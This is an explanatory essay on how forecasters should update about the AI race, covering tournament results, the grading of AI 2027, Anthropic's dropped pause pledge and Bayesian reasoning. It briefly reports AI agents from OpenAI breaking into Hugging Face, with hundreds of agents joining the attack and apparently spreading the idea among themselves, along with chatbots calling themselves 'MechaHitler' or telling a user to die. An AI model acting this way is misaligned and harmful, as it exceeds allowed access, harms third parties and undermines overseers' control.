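Tournament participants also underestimated what the models would be able to do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled by then. Four of the results in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* concern AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on these benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

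Participants who had been accurate on these short-term questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others. Correctly predicting the pace of AI is therefore little evidence that a person's catastrophe estimate is right. Individual forecasters in 2022 also did no better on average than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though that average includes questions on climate technology and weapons as well as AI.

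The most detailed forecast of the race itself is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, had held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed its date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

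In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. On a test of fixing real software bugs, they had expected the best model to score 85% by the middle of 2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than a leading lab did in the scenario. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

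One of their errors was to overstate the leader's advantage. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that the real gap between the top American labs was zero to two months. In the 2013 model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so the leader takes less care in a closer race. The model measures the lead in capability instead of months, so only the direction of this effect carries over. Someone who had believed the whole scenario would have had two surprises by the end of 2025. Progress was slower than expected, which was reassuring because it left more time to develop safeguards, but the race was also tighter, which was worrying.

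Other forecasters made a similar mixture of errors. Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which people predicted AI progress during 2025, and found that the median forecasts were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. But the forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Releases came faster, too. Andrews and Farboodi's list of launches by four labs averages one every 61 days in 2023 and one every 23 days in 2025. One reader of the *AI 2027* grades counted two months and 12 days between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that releases had become more frequent, but before the race began, no one seems to have published a numerical forecast of the time between releases.

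### Details that no one wrote down

Unlike the words "Code Red", some other unforeseen details of the past two years do bear on how dangerous the race is.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that in 2025, models in public use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction covered only behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and users had prompted some of Grok's, so Kokotajlo and Lifland found it hard to decide whether this case counted.

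The events of summer 2026 fit the early predictions less well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Such a pause would not happen in a model where players race however large the danger is, so the old intuition that a big enough danger brings some restraint may be partly right. But the pause covered only part of the work, and that September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI.

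OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival project only if it came close to AGI first, was careful and shared OpenAI's values. None of the early predictions covered what would happen if several labs came close at almost the same time and each doubted that the others were careful enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland described roughly that situation, with leads of two months at most.

### What a reader could have priced in

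Someone who had read the public record by the end of 2022 could have expected most of the later evidence that the forecasts had the right direction. The prediction that labs would compete at the expense of safety was at least nine years old, and OpenAI had published a version of it. She could also have expected labs to loosen their precautions in response to one another, because labs do so in the 2013 model.

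Someone who trusted the superforecasters would have thought a $400 million training run in 2024 far outside the plausible range, while someone who trusted Cotra would have expected a somewhat more expensive one. Both forecasts were public or about to be, so anyone who now says the spending was no surprise should be able to say which one they relied on.

Nobody had put a number on the loss of care, so she could not have accounted for it in advance just by reading what others had written. Any probabilities she gave to mild, typical and extreme racing were her own. The two forecasters compared earlier, who disagreed about how hard the labs would race, could both have cited every prediction made before 2023 in their support. The Charter and *Racing to the Precipice* gave her grounds to expect a race, but she would need a record of her own to show that she had expected a lab to cut its testing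 from six months to a few days.

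## How should the end of Anthropic's pause commitment have moved people?

Nobody recorded how much they expected safety testing to shrink, but people did argue in public about whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause. The company made that promise in September 2023 and dropped it on 24 February 2026. Several people in that argument left enough of a record to compare what they expected with how they reacted.

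### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), from 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay the release of new ones, whenever the company could build them faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable of them.

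According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic at first allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, published in October 2024, had a much broader exception. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate.

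Anthropic had also given up some smaller promises, which it lists at the end of version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it widened the group of insiders that those safeguards did not have to stop. It gave a reason each time, but a forecaster who followed these revisions had some warning by February 2026. If she had already raised her estimate because of them, the larger change should have surprised her less.

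### What replaced it

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. The stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, which it once promised to adopt alone, are now mostly recommendations to the industry.

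An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if every rival with such a model can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions. But if the top American labs are within two months of one another, as the graders of *AI 2027* judged, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead.

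Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it is well ahead.

### Karnofsky's defence

The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the same day. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3. He disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

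Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to give companies a reason to work faster on safeguards, and to try out practices that governments could later require. He also hoped the policies would help people agree about how dangerous AI was becoming. A company could do all of this without pausing while others continued. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested an escape clause in case incautious rivals rushed ahead. Karnofsky says he never thought careful companies should slow down when others would not.

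He also regarded the first RSP as a draft. He says he would have argued for something far less ambitious if he had known that people would treat every loosening as dishonourable. He thinks that nobody understands AI risk well enough to write rigid rules years in advance, and that a bad rule can draw a safety team away from more useful work.

Karnofsky's case against pausing alone depends on a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that stopped work in this grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would treat its pause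 as an opportunity. He adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible person to propose a draw, so falling behind could make a regulated slowdown less likely.

The pledge also put pressure on the people who assessed the risk. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have had enormous consequences for the company. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt pressure to find that its models were still below the thresholds.

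That argument is strong, because a company that must stop when it finds danger has a reason not to find it. Karnofsky's point that the policy was always open to revision is accurate but less persuasive. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The site may have reserved the right to change its policy, but its users would still say it had broken a promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and he thinks pausing alone could still be right in some future circumstances.

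### Who was surprised

People reacted differently depending on what they had expected, though anger didn't reliably indicate surprise. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in his post of 1 April 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the faintest credence in the policy. He asked people to update, and not to be surprised in the same direction every time. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic, told Karnofsky that the weakening "was priced in", and complained instead that Anthropic had failed to campaign for an industry-wide pause. Williams and Freund were less worried than some others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

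Habryka was angry about something he had predicted. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from hackers working for governments. He thought that level of security was out of reach and told people to assume Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. In his view, the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

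Hubinger defended the policy in 2023, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the document. After version 3 came out, he said he had been explaining what the policy's conditions were, not whether Anthropic might later change them. He also said that people should now have less faith in such policies, because the case for them had depended on governments turning them into regulation. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement. But he thought Hubinger's 2023 comment was a poor example of it.

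According to Thomas, staff had been able to follow early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025. An employee who read that discussion could have lowered her confidence in the pledge a year before the public had reason to.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had broken important promises, but that it was right to say so before they came due. The change reminded him of an earlier episode, when many people had understood from Anthropic employees that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. One reader of his post, who had been much more trusting than he was, had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value. The reader said the change had exposed their own incompetence at judging whom to trust.

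### A market on the pause

A play-money market on Manifold tracked one version of the question. In 2023 Hubinger said there was a reasonable chance that Anthropic's security commitments would lead it to pause. Habryka doubted it and set up the market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, on whether those commitments would delay its work on more powerful models for at least a month. The market was at 35% when an early reader checked it. It had fallen to 21% by February 2025, to 11% by October 2025, and close to zero by April 2026, after the policy changed.

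If the price did not rise again over the winter, it could fall by at most 11 points when Anthropic dropped the pledge. It had already fallen by more than twice that much. A gradual fall like this is normal, as with the forecast of a joint pause by the labs.

However, a low price did not mean that traders expected Anthropic to break its word, because the market could have resolved to "no" whether Anthropic kept the pledge or abandoned it. Habryka's reason for doubting a pause in 2023 was that the ASL-3 security measures were a checklist the company could simply complete. If it finished the list in time, it would keep its promise without pausing. Anthropic did put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, and in its announcement of version 3 it called the cost reasonable (Anthropic, 2026).

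One trader did consider the second possibility, and asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped its current commitments. Habryka replied that he would resolve the market to "no" unless the new commitments were at least roughly as strong throughout, because the old ones would turn out not to have mattered. Another user gave about a 5% chance of a pause long enough to solve the safety problems properly. Both comments are better records of what people expected beforehand than the market price, because they show what the writer had in mind.

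### Three forecasters and one likelihood ratio

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the news should have moved people who started with different beliefs. Let H be the hypothesis that companies drop their safety pledges when keeping them becomes costly. Suppose Anthropic had a 70% chance of dropping its pledge by February 2026 if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false. The likelihood ratio of the drop is then 7. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, the ratio would have been 30 to 90, or one-third.

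| Prior for H | Chance given to the drop | H after the drop | H if the pledge had held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67% | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% | 43.8% | 3.6% |

The sceptic in the top row gains only about 4 percentage points, while the undecided forecaster gains 37.5 and the trusting one gains about 34. But all three multiply their odds on H by seven. The sceptic's odds rise from 19:1 to 133:1, the undecided forecaster's from 1:1 to 7:1, and the trusting one's from 1:9 to 7:9. The news is equally strong evidence for each of them, but the sceptic starts at 95% and can gain at most 5 points.

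The forecasters still disagree afterwards. The trusting forecaster thinks H slightly more likely to be false than true, and she has made no mistake if her initial 10% was reasonable. The probability they give to another company dropping a similar pledge under similar pressure rises from 67% to 70% for the sceptic, from 40% to 62.5% for the undecided forecaster, and from 16% to 36% for the trusting one.

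The sceptic was 95% sure of H but gave the drop itself only a 67% chance. A person can be nearly certain that costly pledges give way without knowing that this one would do so by this date. If she now says she was sure that Anthropic would drop it, she is overstating what she expected. If the pledge had held, she would have had to lower her credence in H by almost 9 points. Someone with no credence at all in such pledges, and so a prior of 100%, would not have moved either way, and nothing any company did could change that person's mind.

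The result depends heavily on the 10%, which is the main point of disagreement between Karnofsky and his critics. If he is right that the policy was an early draft with serious design flaws, then even a company that keeps its promises when that is hard might well have rewritten it. If the chance of that were 35% rather than 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and the three forecasters would end at about 97%, 67% and 18%.

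There is evidence for both figures. Karnofsky had argued for escape clauses from the beginning, and Habryka accepts that he was consistent. But Anthropic had called the commitment unilateral and singled it out as notable. Karnofsky also says that a central reason for the decision was that keeping the pledge could mean stopping for years, which is close to what H predicts. A ratio somewhat below 7 seems fair for someone who had read his earlier writing, and one nearer 7 for someone who had relied on what Anthropic and its staff said.

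Turning these figures into catastrophe estimates requires further assumptions. Suppose all three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if pledges give way and 20% if they hold, and the news affects their estimates only by changing how likely they think H is. The undecided forecaster's catastrophe estimate then rises from 25% to 28.75%, the trusting one's from 21% to 24.4%, and the sceptic's from 29.5% to 29.9%. The rise would be larger for anyone who thinks the change also did direct harm. Williams and Freund, for instance, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

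### Was the prediction on record?

Yudkowsky also wanted people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A LessWrong reader asked where he had done so, searched with help from an AI research tool, and found no written prediction. The closest match was a passage in a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, about companies that cannot bear to miss out on the money. Yudkowsky had even given Anthropic some credit, in a post on X, for being willing to keep testing its models as they grew. The research institute he founded had argued that tests could not prove a model safe, which would make the policy insufficient but not necessarily empty.

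Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made several predictions of this kind in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at a 2024 conference, with 30 or more people in the room. The first reader was not satisfied, because people remember old conversations differently and most of those Yudkowsky was asking to update had not been there.

By the end they largely agreed that the people who heard Yudkowsky should give him credit, and that others could too if two or three witnesses separately recalled what he had said. The first reader added that anyone can be taken at their word about what they privately believed, but that Yudkowsky was also asking to be trusted as a forecaster, which requires better evidence. As an example of such evidence, the reader pointed to Mikhail Samin's post "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". Samin published it on 29 November 2025,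 three months before the change, so anyone can check what he wrote.

To show that they can tell weak pledges from strong ones, forecasters must say beforehand which promises companies will keep, as well as which they will break. Someone who expects every company to break every promise that is hard to keep will be right whenever one does. Even a perfect record of this prediction would therefore not show how well Yudkowsky can tell such pledges apart.

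### Should people tally only how things end up?

Yudkowsky told anyone checking whether his cynicism was right to "tally only how things *end up*". He did not want people to declare him wrong whenever a company made a new promise or gave some arguable sign of hope.

He is right about new promises. Companies have reasons to publish safety policies whether or not they will keep their word. Suppose 90% of the companies that will keep their word would publish one, and 80% of those that won't. An undecided forecaster who sees a new policy should then lower her probability for H from 50% to 47%, which is too small a change to treat the policy as a refutation.

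It is hard to decide when a pledge has ended. A broken pledge ends on the day the company breaks it, but a pledge with no expiry date can hold for years without counting as finished. If 20 pledges each had a 10% chance of failing each year, about 5 would have failed after three years and 15 would still be standing. With a 40% chance, about 16 would have failed and 4 would be standing. Someone who counts only the finished cases will find only failures in both situations, although pledges are much more reliable in the first.

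A person who follows the rule this way can expect her cynicism to grow whatever companies do, like the judge who saw guilt in both fear and calm. She could fix this by choosing a date and a test for each pledge in advance. If the test has come and the company has kept its pledge even though doing so was expensive, the case counts against H. Pledges that have not yet been tested should count for very little.

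Yudkowsky applies his rule less crudely than this. He recalled that every time an AI company had promised to do something safe and expensive later, it had backed out when the time came, but he allowed one exception. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, turned down higher offers to sell it to Google, which promised an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Google then broke its side of the deal, but Hassabis had kept his. Still, the list comes from Yudkowsky's memory, and broken promises are easier to remember than kept ones.

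A fair tally should count Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards as a promise kept. The policy required them, and the company built them, which Karnofsky says took sustained effort from many teams with other priorities. But this hardly counts against H, which concerns pledges that become burdensome. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, and it gave up the part of the policy that might have stopped its work for years.

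### Evidence in the other direction

Anthropic has also done cautious things that no pledge clearly required. In April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

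Holding back a leading model for about two months probably cost the company sales, so it is some evidence that the company cares about safety. But version 3 of the policy no longer listed cyber operations among its risk categories, as Williams and Freund note. No hacking threshold in the policy forced the decision, so the restriction is not clearly a kept pledge. A company with no interest in safety might also have limited the release for publicity or for fear of being blamed for an attack. If the restriction had a 30% chance under H and a 45% chance otherwise, it would lower the probability of H from 87.5% to 82%.

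Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the name the US defence department now uses, is harder to explain as good business. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* mentions tension between the company and defence officials over safeguards around the time of version 3. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises on pausing, gives it credit for standing up for its beliefs in that dispute. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who considers self-regulation a farce, also praises the company for this.

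Suppose such a stand had a 30% chance under H and a 60% chance otherwise. After the dropped pledge, the Mythos restriction and this stand, the sceptic's probability of H is 98%, the undecided forecaster's is 70% and the trusting one's is 21%. For the last two, this reverses nearly half or more of February's increase. But the same leaders made all these decisions, so the two cautious acts are probably not independent. If so, the forecasters should lower their probabilities by less.

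The two acts are also better evidence that Anthropic will make large sacrifices when its leaders think it right than that it will keep its promises. Mowshowitz has more hope for a lab that takes a stand today than for one that promises to take a stand later. A company could be willing to make such sacrifices and still feel free to drop an old promise when its leaders no longer agree with it. Karnofsky's defence describes roughly such a company. Someone who believes him should become more confident that Anthropic will sometimes be careful, but not that its published commitments can be used to predict when.

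Mowshowitz has said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and seriously hurts itself by doing so, he will say publicly that he was wrong, and he has asked his readers to remind him. The appendix to version 3 offers a narrower test. If Anthropic builds a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead of every rival, and delays it until the company can argue strongly that the risk is contained, it will have kept a pledge that was hard to keep. The sceptic should then lower her 95% by several points. If she would not, her real estimate was closer to 100% all along.

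## When should a forecaster move further than the rule allows?

Conservation of expected evidence does not limit how far a forecaster's stated estimate should move if she never believed it. The theorem applies only if she had a coherent prior, meaning that her stated numbers were her real probabilities and covered both what she might see and what it would show. It also assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, so that on seeing E she moves to the P(H|E) she already held. People often don't meet these conditions, and then they should sometimes move much further than the ceiling permits and sometimes not move at all.

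### A number that did not match the belief

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, and laughed. He later read *Superintelligence*, took its argument seriously and worked on the subject for years, mostly without feeling afraid. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. He says his head was convinced while his gut still expected normal life to continue. At the time, he took this calm as a sign that his head might be wrong.

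The new language models alarmed him in early 2023, even though he had expected them to improve fast. The public start of the race also made an abstract idea concrete. He accepts that some of his extra worry might have been a proper response to evidence, but suspects most of it was a mistake he should have corrected earlier.

In a study from April 2023, researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated village, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith read about it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months before that such agents would soon exist, and he had agreed. He compares the experience to that of a patient who has always known she will die but grasps it only when a doctor shows her the scans.

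Suppose a forecaster said in 2022 that labs were 95% likely to race and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A year later the labs are racing and her estimate is 30%. The ceiling allows her only 10.5%. If 30% is right for a world in which labs race, her 2022 estimate should have been at least 28.5% (95% of 30%). So the news can account for at most 1.5 points of her 20-point rise, and the other 18.5 or more correct an old mistake. She should still make the whole move if her reasons support 30%. But she can't say that the race changed her mind, and she should admit that 10% was wrong when she gave it. She should also recheck any other estimates she made the same way.

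Carlsmith more than doubled his own 2021 estimate of 5% soon after making it. Under the one-in-x rule, he should have thought there was less than an even chance of ever doing that. He says he may have seen enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but he may also have just been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops".

His first reason for preferring this to a defence of the old number is that people rarely have the full set of expectations that the theorem assumes. He imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next American president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. A critic objects that she should have been almost certain never to move so far. The critic is right about the arithmetic, but she was only making up very small numbers.

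Carlsmith's other reason is that consistency can preserve a mistake. The sceptic who put the risk at one in five million might see some frightening demonstrations and want to say 20%. If he stays consistent with his old estimate, which made such a rise practically impossible, he will hardly move whatever he sees. Carlsmith thinks the sceptic should learn what he can from his earlier self, who may have known something he has since forgotten, but should learn more from what he sees now. Carlsmith also suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty hold people back more than respect for their past estimates does, so he doesn't want anyone to mock people for changing their minds.

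### A possibility she had not considered

Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the hypotheses a forecaster already has. Suppose that before the break-in at Hugging Face she had considered only two: that each of OpenAI's agents would independently join such an attack with a probability of 1%, or of 5%. About 700 of 1,200 agents joined, which favours 5% so strongly that a correct update makes her practically certain of it. She will then expect about 60 of the next 1,200 agents to attack, which is absurd when about 700 of the last 1,200 did.

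She hasn't considered the hypothesis that agents pass ideas to one another. When she adds it, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe may move a long way, and the theorem doesn't limit how far, because she had no earlier probability for the hypothesis. She should admit that her old estimate covered only the possibilities she had thought of.

A forecaster can also change her forecast because of facts she has known for a long time. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a policy that let it lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. Someone who had read both policies might realise only later that if either company relaxed its safeguards, the other might have grounds to do the same, and neither would have broken its own rules. She would have seen no new evidence, but it seems reasonable for her to be more worried.

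Standard probability theory has trouble explaining why. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised the difficulty that philosophers now call the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained a small, unexpected shift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century, but other physicists found the argument very powerful. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after evidence e as:

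P(T|e) = P(T) × P(e|T)/P(e)

If everyone already knows e, then P(e) and P(e|T) are both 1, so P(T|e) equals P(T). Mercury's orbit would then have given physicists no reason to believe Einstein. Glymour points out that supposing they were only nearly certain of the shift in the orbit hardly helps. If P(e) was 99% and the theory implies e, the theory's probability rises by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1%. The same limit applies to a forecaster who was nearly certain of a race.

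One natural reply is to use the probability that physicists would have given the shift if they had not known about it. That works for a coin, because there is a moment just before the toss. But astronomers became sure of Mercury's shift gradually, through calculations in the middle of the nineteenth century, around 1890 and in 1912, so Glymour sees no single earlier probability to go back to. People likewise became convinced of the AI race at different times, some by a mathematical model in 2013, some by OpenAI's Charter in 2018 and some by Google's "Code Red".

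In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber replied that the problem comes from the standard theory's unrealistic assumption that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of every hypothesis at once. Real scientists have to work these consequences out. He argued that not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress. On his account, scientists became more confident in 1915 because they discovered that Einstein's theory implied the shift. He proposed giving such logical claims probabilities of their own.

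In his numerical example, someone is certain of the evidence and gives the theory a 40% chance. She also gives a 40% chance to the claim that the theory implies the evidence, and a 30% chance to both being true. If she works out that the theory implies the evidence, her probability for the theory rises to 75% (30 divided by 40). If she works out that it doesn't, her probability falls to about 17% (10 divided by 60). The weighted average of 75% and 17% is the 40% she started with, so the theorem also holds when she learns from reasoning instead of observation.

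The usual limits apply to the forecaster who noticed how the two policies fitted together only if she had already considered the possibility and given it a probability. If it had never occurred to her, a large update can be justified, and she should say that she had the facts but missed what they implied.

Garber makes an exception for hypotheses built to fit the evidence. Someone who designs a theory to explain a fact gains no confidence in it from finding that it does. A person who decided in March 2026 that labs always abandon their pledges, because Anthropic had just abandoned one, has already used that evidence to form the theory. She needs to ask how probable she would have found the theory a month earlier, then check whether it fits any other evidence.

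Philosophers still disagree about the solution. Garber quotes Glymour as accepting that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but doubting that probabilities explain which connections count. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, argues that solutions like Garber's cannot work and that ordinary Bayesian theory can handle the problem. A forecaster doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree, since both sides accept that a person can properly become more confident by thinking about what she already knows.

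### A later self she should not trust

The theorem describes what a person's evidence would support, which may not be what she will actually believe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle about actual future beliefs, called reflection, that he had first proposed in 1984. Write p₀ for her probabilities today and p₁ for her probabilities at some later time. The 1984 version is:

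p₀(A | p₁(A) = n) = n

If she supposes that tomorrow she will give A a 70% chance, then on that supposition she should give it a 70% chance today. Her present estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold. For someone who is sure to update properly on true information, this requirement is the same as conservation of expected evidence. For anyone else the requirement is stronger, because she must defer to her later self whatever state that self is in.

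Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would change what he wanted and had himself tied to the mast. Carlsmith's example is someone with a fear of flying who knows that, once she is on the plane, she will feel that it is much more likely to crash. She should not raise her estimate of the risk to match while she is still at home.

Van Fraassen answered with a weaker rule: a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she might later hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although his own manual guarantees that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. The forecaster's procedure is faulty, and van Fraassen thinks a conscientious professional would want to fix it even if no one could win money from him. The judge in the witch trials also breaks this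 rule.

The nervous flyer also fails the principle if she is certain to board, because every estimate she will have in the air is higher than the one she has at home. But in her case the later estimates are at fault. One way to repair the principle is to apply it only when a person is certain she will have learned true things and updated on them properly.

Dramatic news about labs can affect a forecaster the way the plane affects the flyer. Suppose her catastrophe estimate is 30%, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that another researcher will resign within a year with a warning that spreads as widely as Coxon's. She knows from experience that the risk will feel like 50% on the evening she reads it. These figures are inconsistent. A 90% chance of being at 50% contributes 45 percentage points to her expected future estimate, so her estimate today should be at least 45%, even if she would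 drop to zero after a year without such a resignation.

Either her current estimate of 30% is too low, or fear will make her later estimate of 50% too high. To find out which, she can ask while she is calm how much more likely such a resignation is if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. If she thinks somebody would resign in either case, the resignation itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1. She should then stay at about 30% when it happens and admit that her alarm is not evidence of danger. If she concludes instead that 50% would be the better estimate, she should raise her estimate now and admit that she had been complacent.

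Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, and he usually sides with his later self, who will have more data. He also thinks some things are hard to appreciate from a distance. He writes that he trusts a soldier to know what a casualty is, though a journalist may have the correct number of casualties. He insists that the policy apply in both directions, so a forecaster who would defer to a more frightened later self can't dismiss a calmer one as biased. He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort, and he notes that evidence doesn't work that way.

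Sometimes, though, a forecaster has a specific reason to distrust her calmer future self. A researcher about to join a lab may expect that within two years she will consider racing less dangerous. She should already be a little less worried if she expects to change her mind because she will see how carefully the lab tests its models, but not if she expects to change it because her friends will work there and she will own shares in the company. She might even write down her present estimate and her reasons so that she can compare them with what she thinks later.

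### Errors that look predictable afterwards

A forecaster can also satisfy the theorem and still be surprised in the same direction for years. Economists have found this pattern in professional forecasts of American interest rates. Between 1981 and 2019, the average forecast of the three-month rate a year ahead was too high by about 0.7 percentage points, and errors tended to be followed by errors in the same direction. Many economists concluded that the forecasters were using their information badly.

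Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, offer another explanation, which is that nobody knew how interest rates work and forecasters had to learn it from the data. In their model, the rate in each quarter is the sum of a lasting part μ and a passing part x:

yₜ = μₜ + xₜ

A change in the lasting part is permanent, while a change in the passing part fades at a rate set by a parameter ρ. If ρ is 0.95, 95% of a disturbance remains the next quarter, and if ρ is 0.4, 40% remains. Another parameter, γ, sets how much of the movement is lasting.

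The simulated forecasters started in 1951, believing that most changes in interest rates fade fairly soon. That was reasonable, because the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history and rates had been stable. Rates then climbed for three decades and fell for almost four. The simulated forecasters used Bayes' rule to update on each quarter's data, but still made the same kinds of errors as the real ones.

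To check that the model was not causing the repeated errors, Farmer and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which they set the true values. When the forecasters' initial beliefs about ρ were centred on 0.4 and its true value was 0.95, their errors tended to repeat. After almost 70 years of learning, their estimates of both parameters were still, on average, well below the true values. The pattern disappeared when their initial beliefs were centred on the truth, and it reversed when they initially expected changes to last too long.

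The forecasters learned slowly because a single quarter shows little about the long run. When a change lasted longer than they expected, they could not tell whether ρ or γ was responsible. They could not use their past errors to do better, because they had already taken those errors into account. At every point they expected their future forecasts to be right on average.

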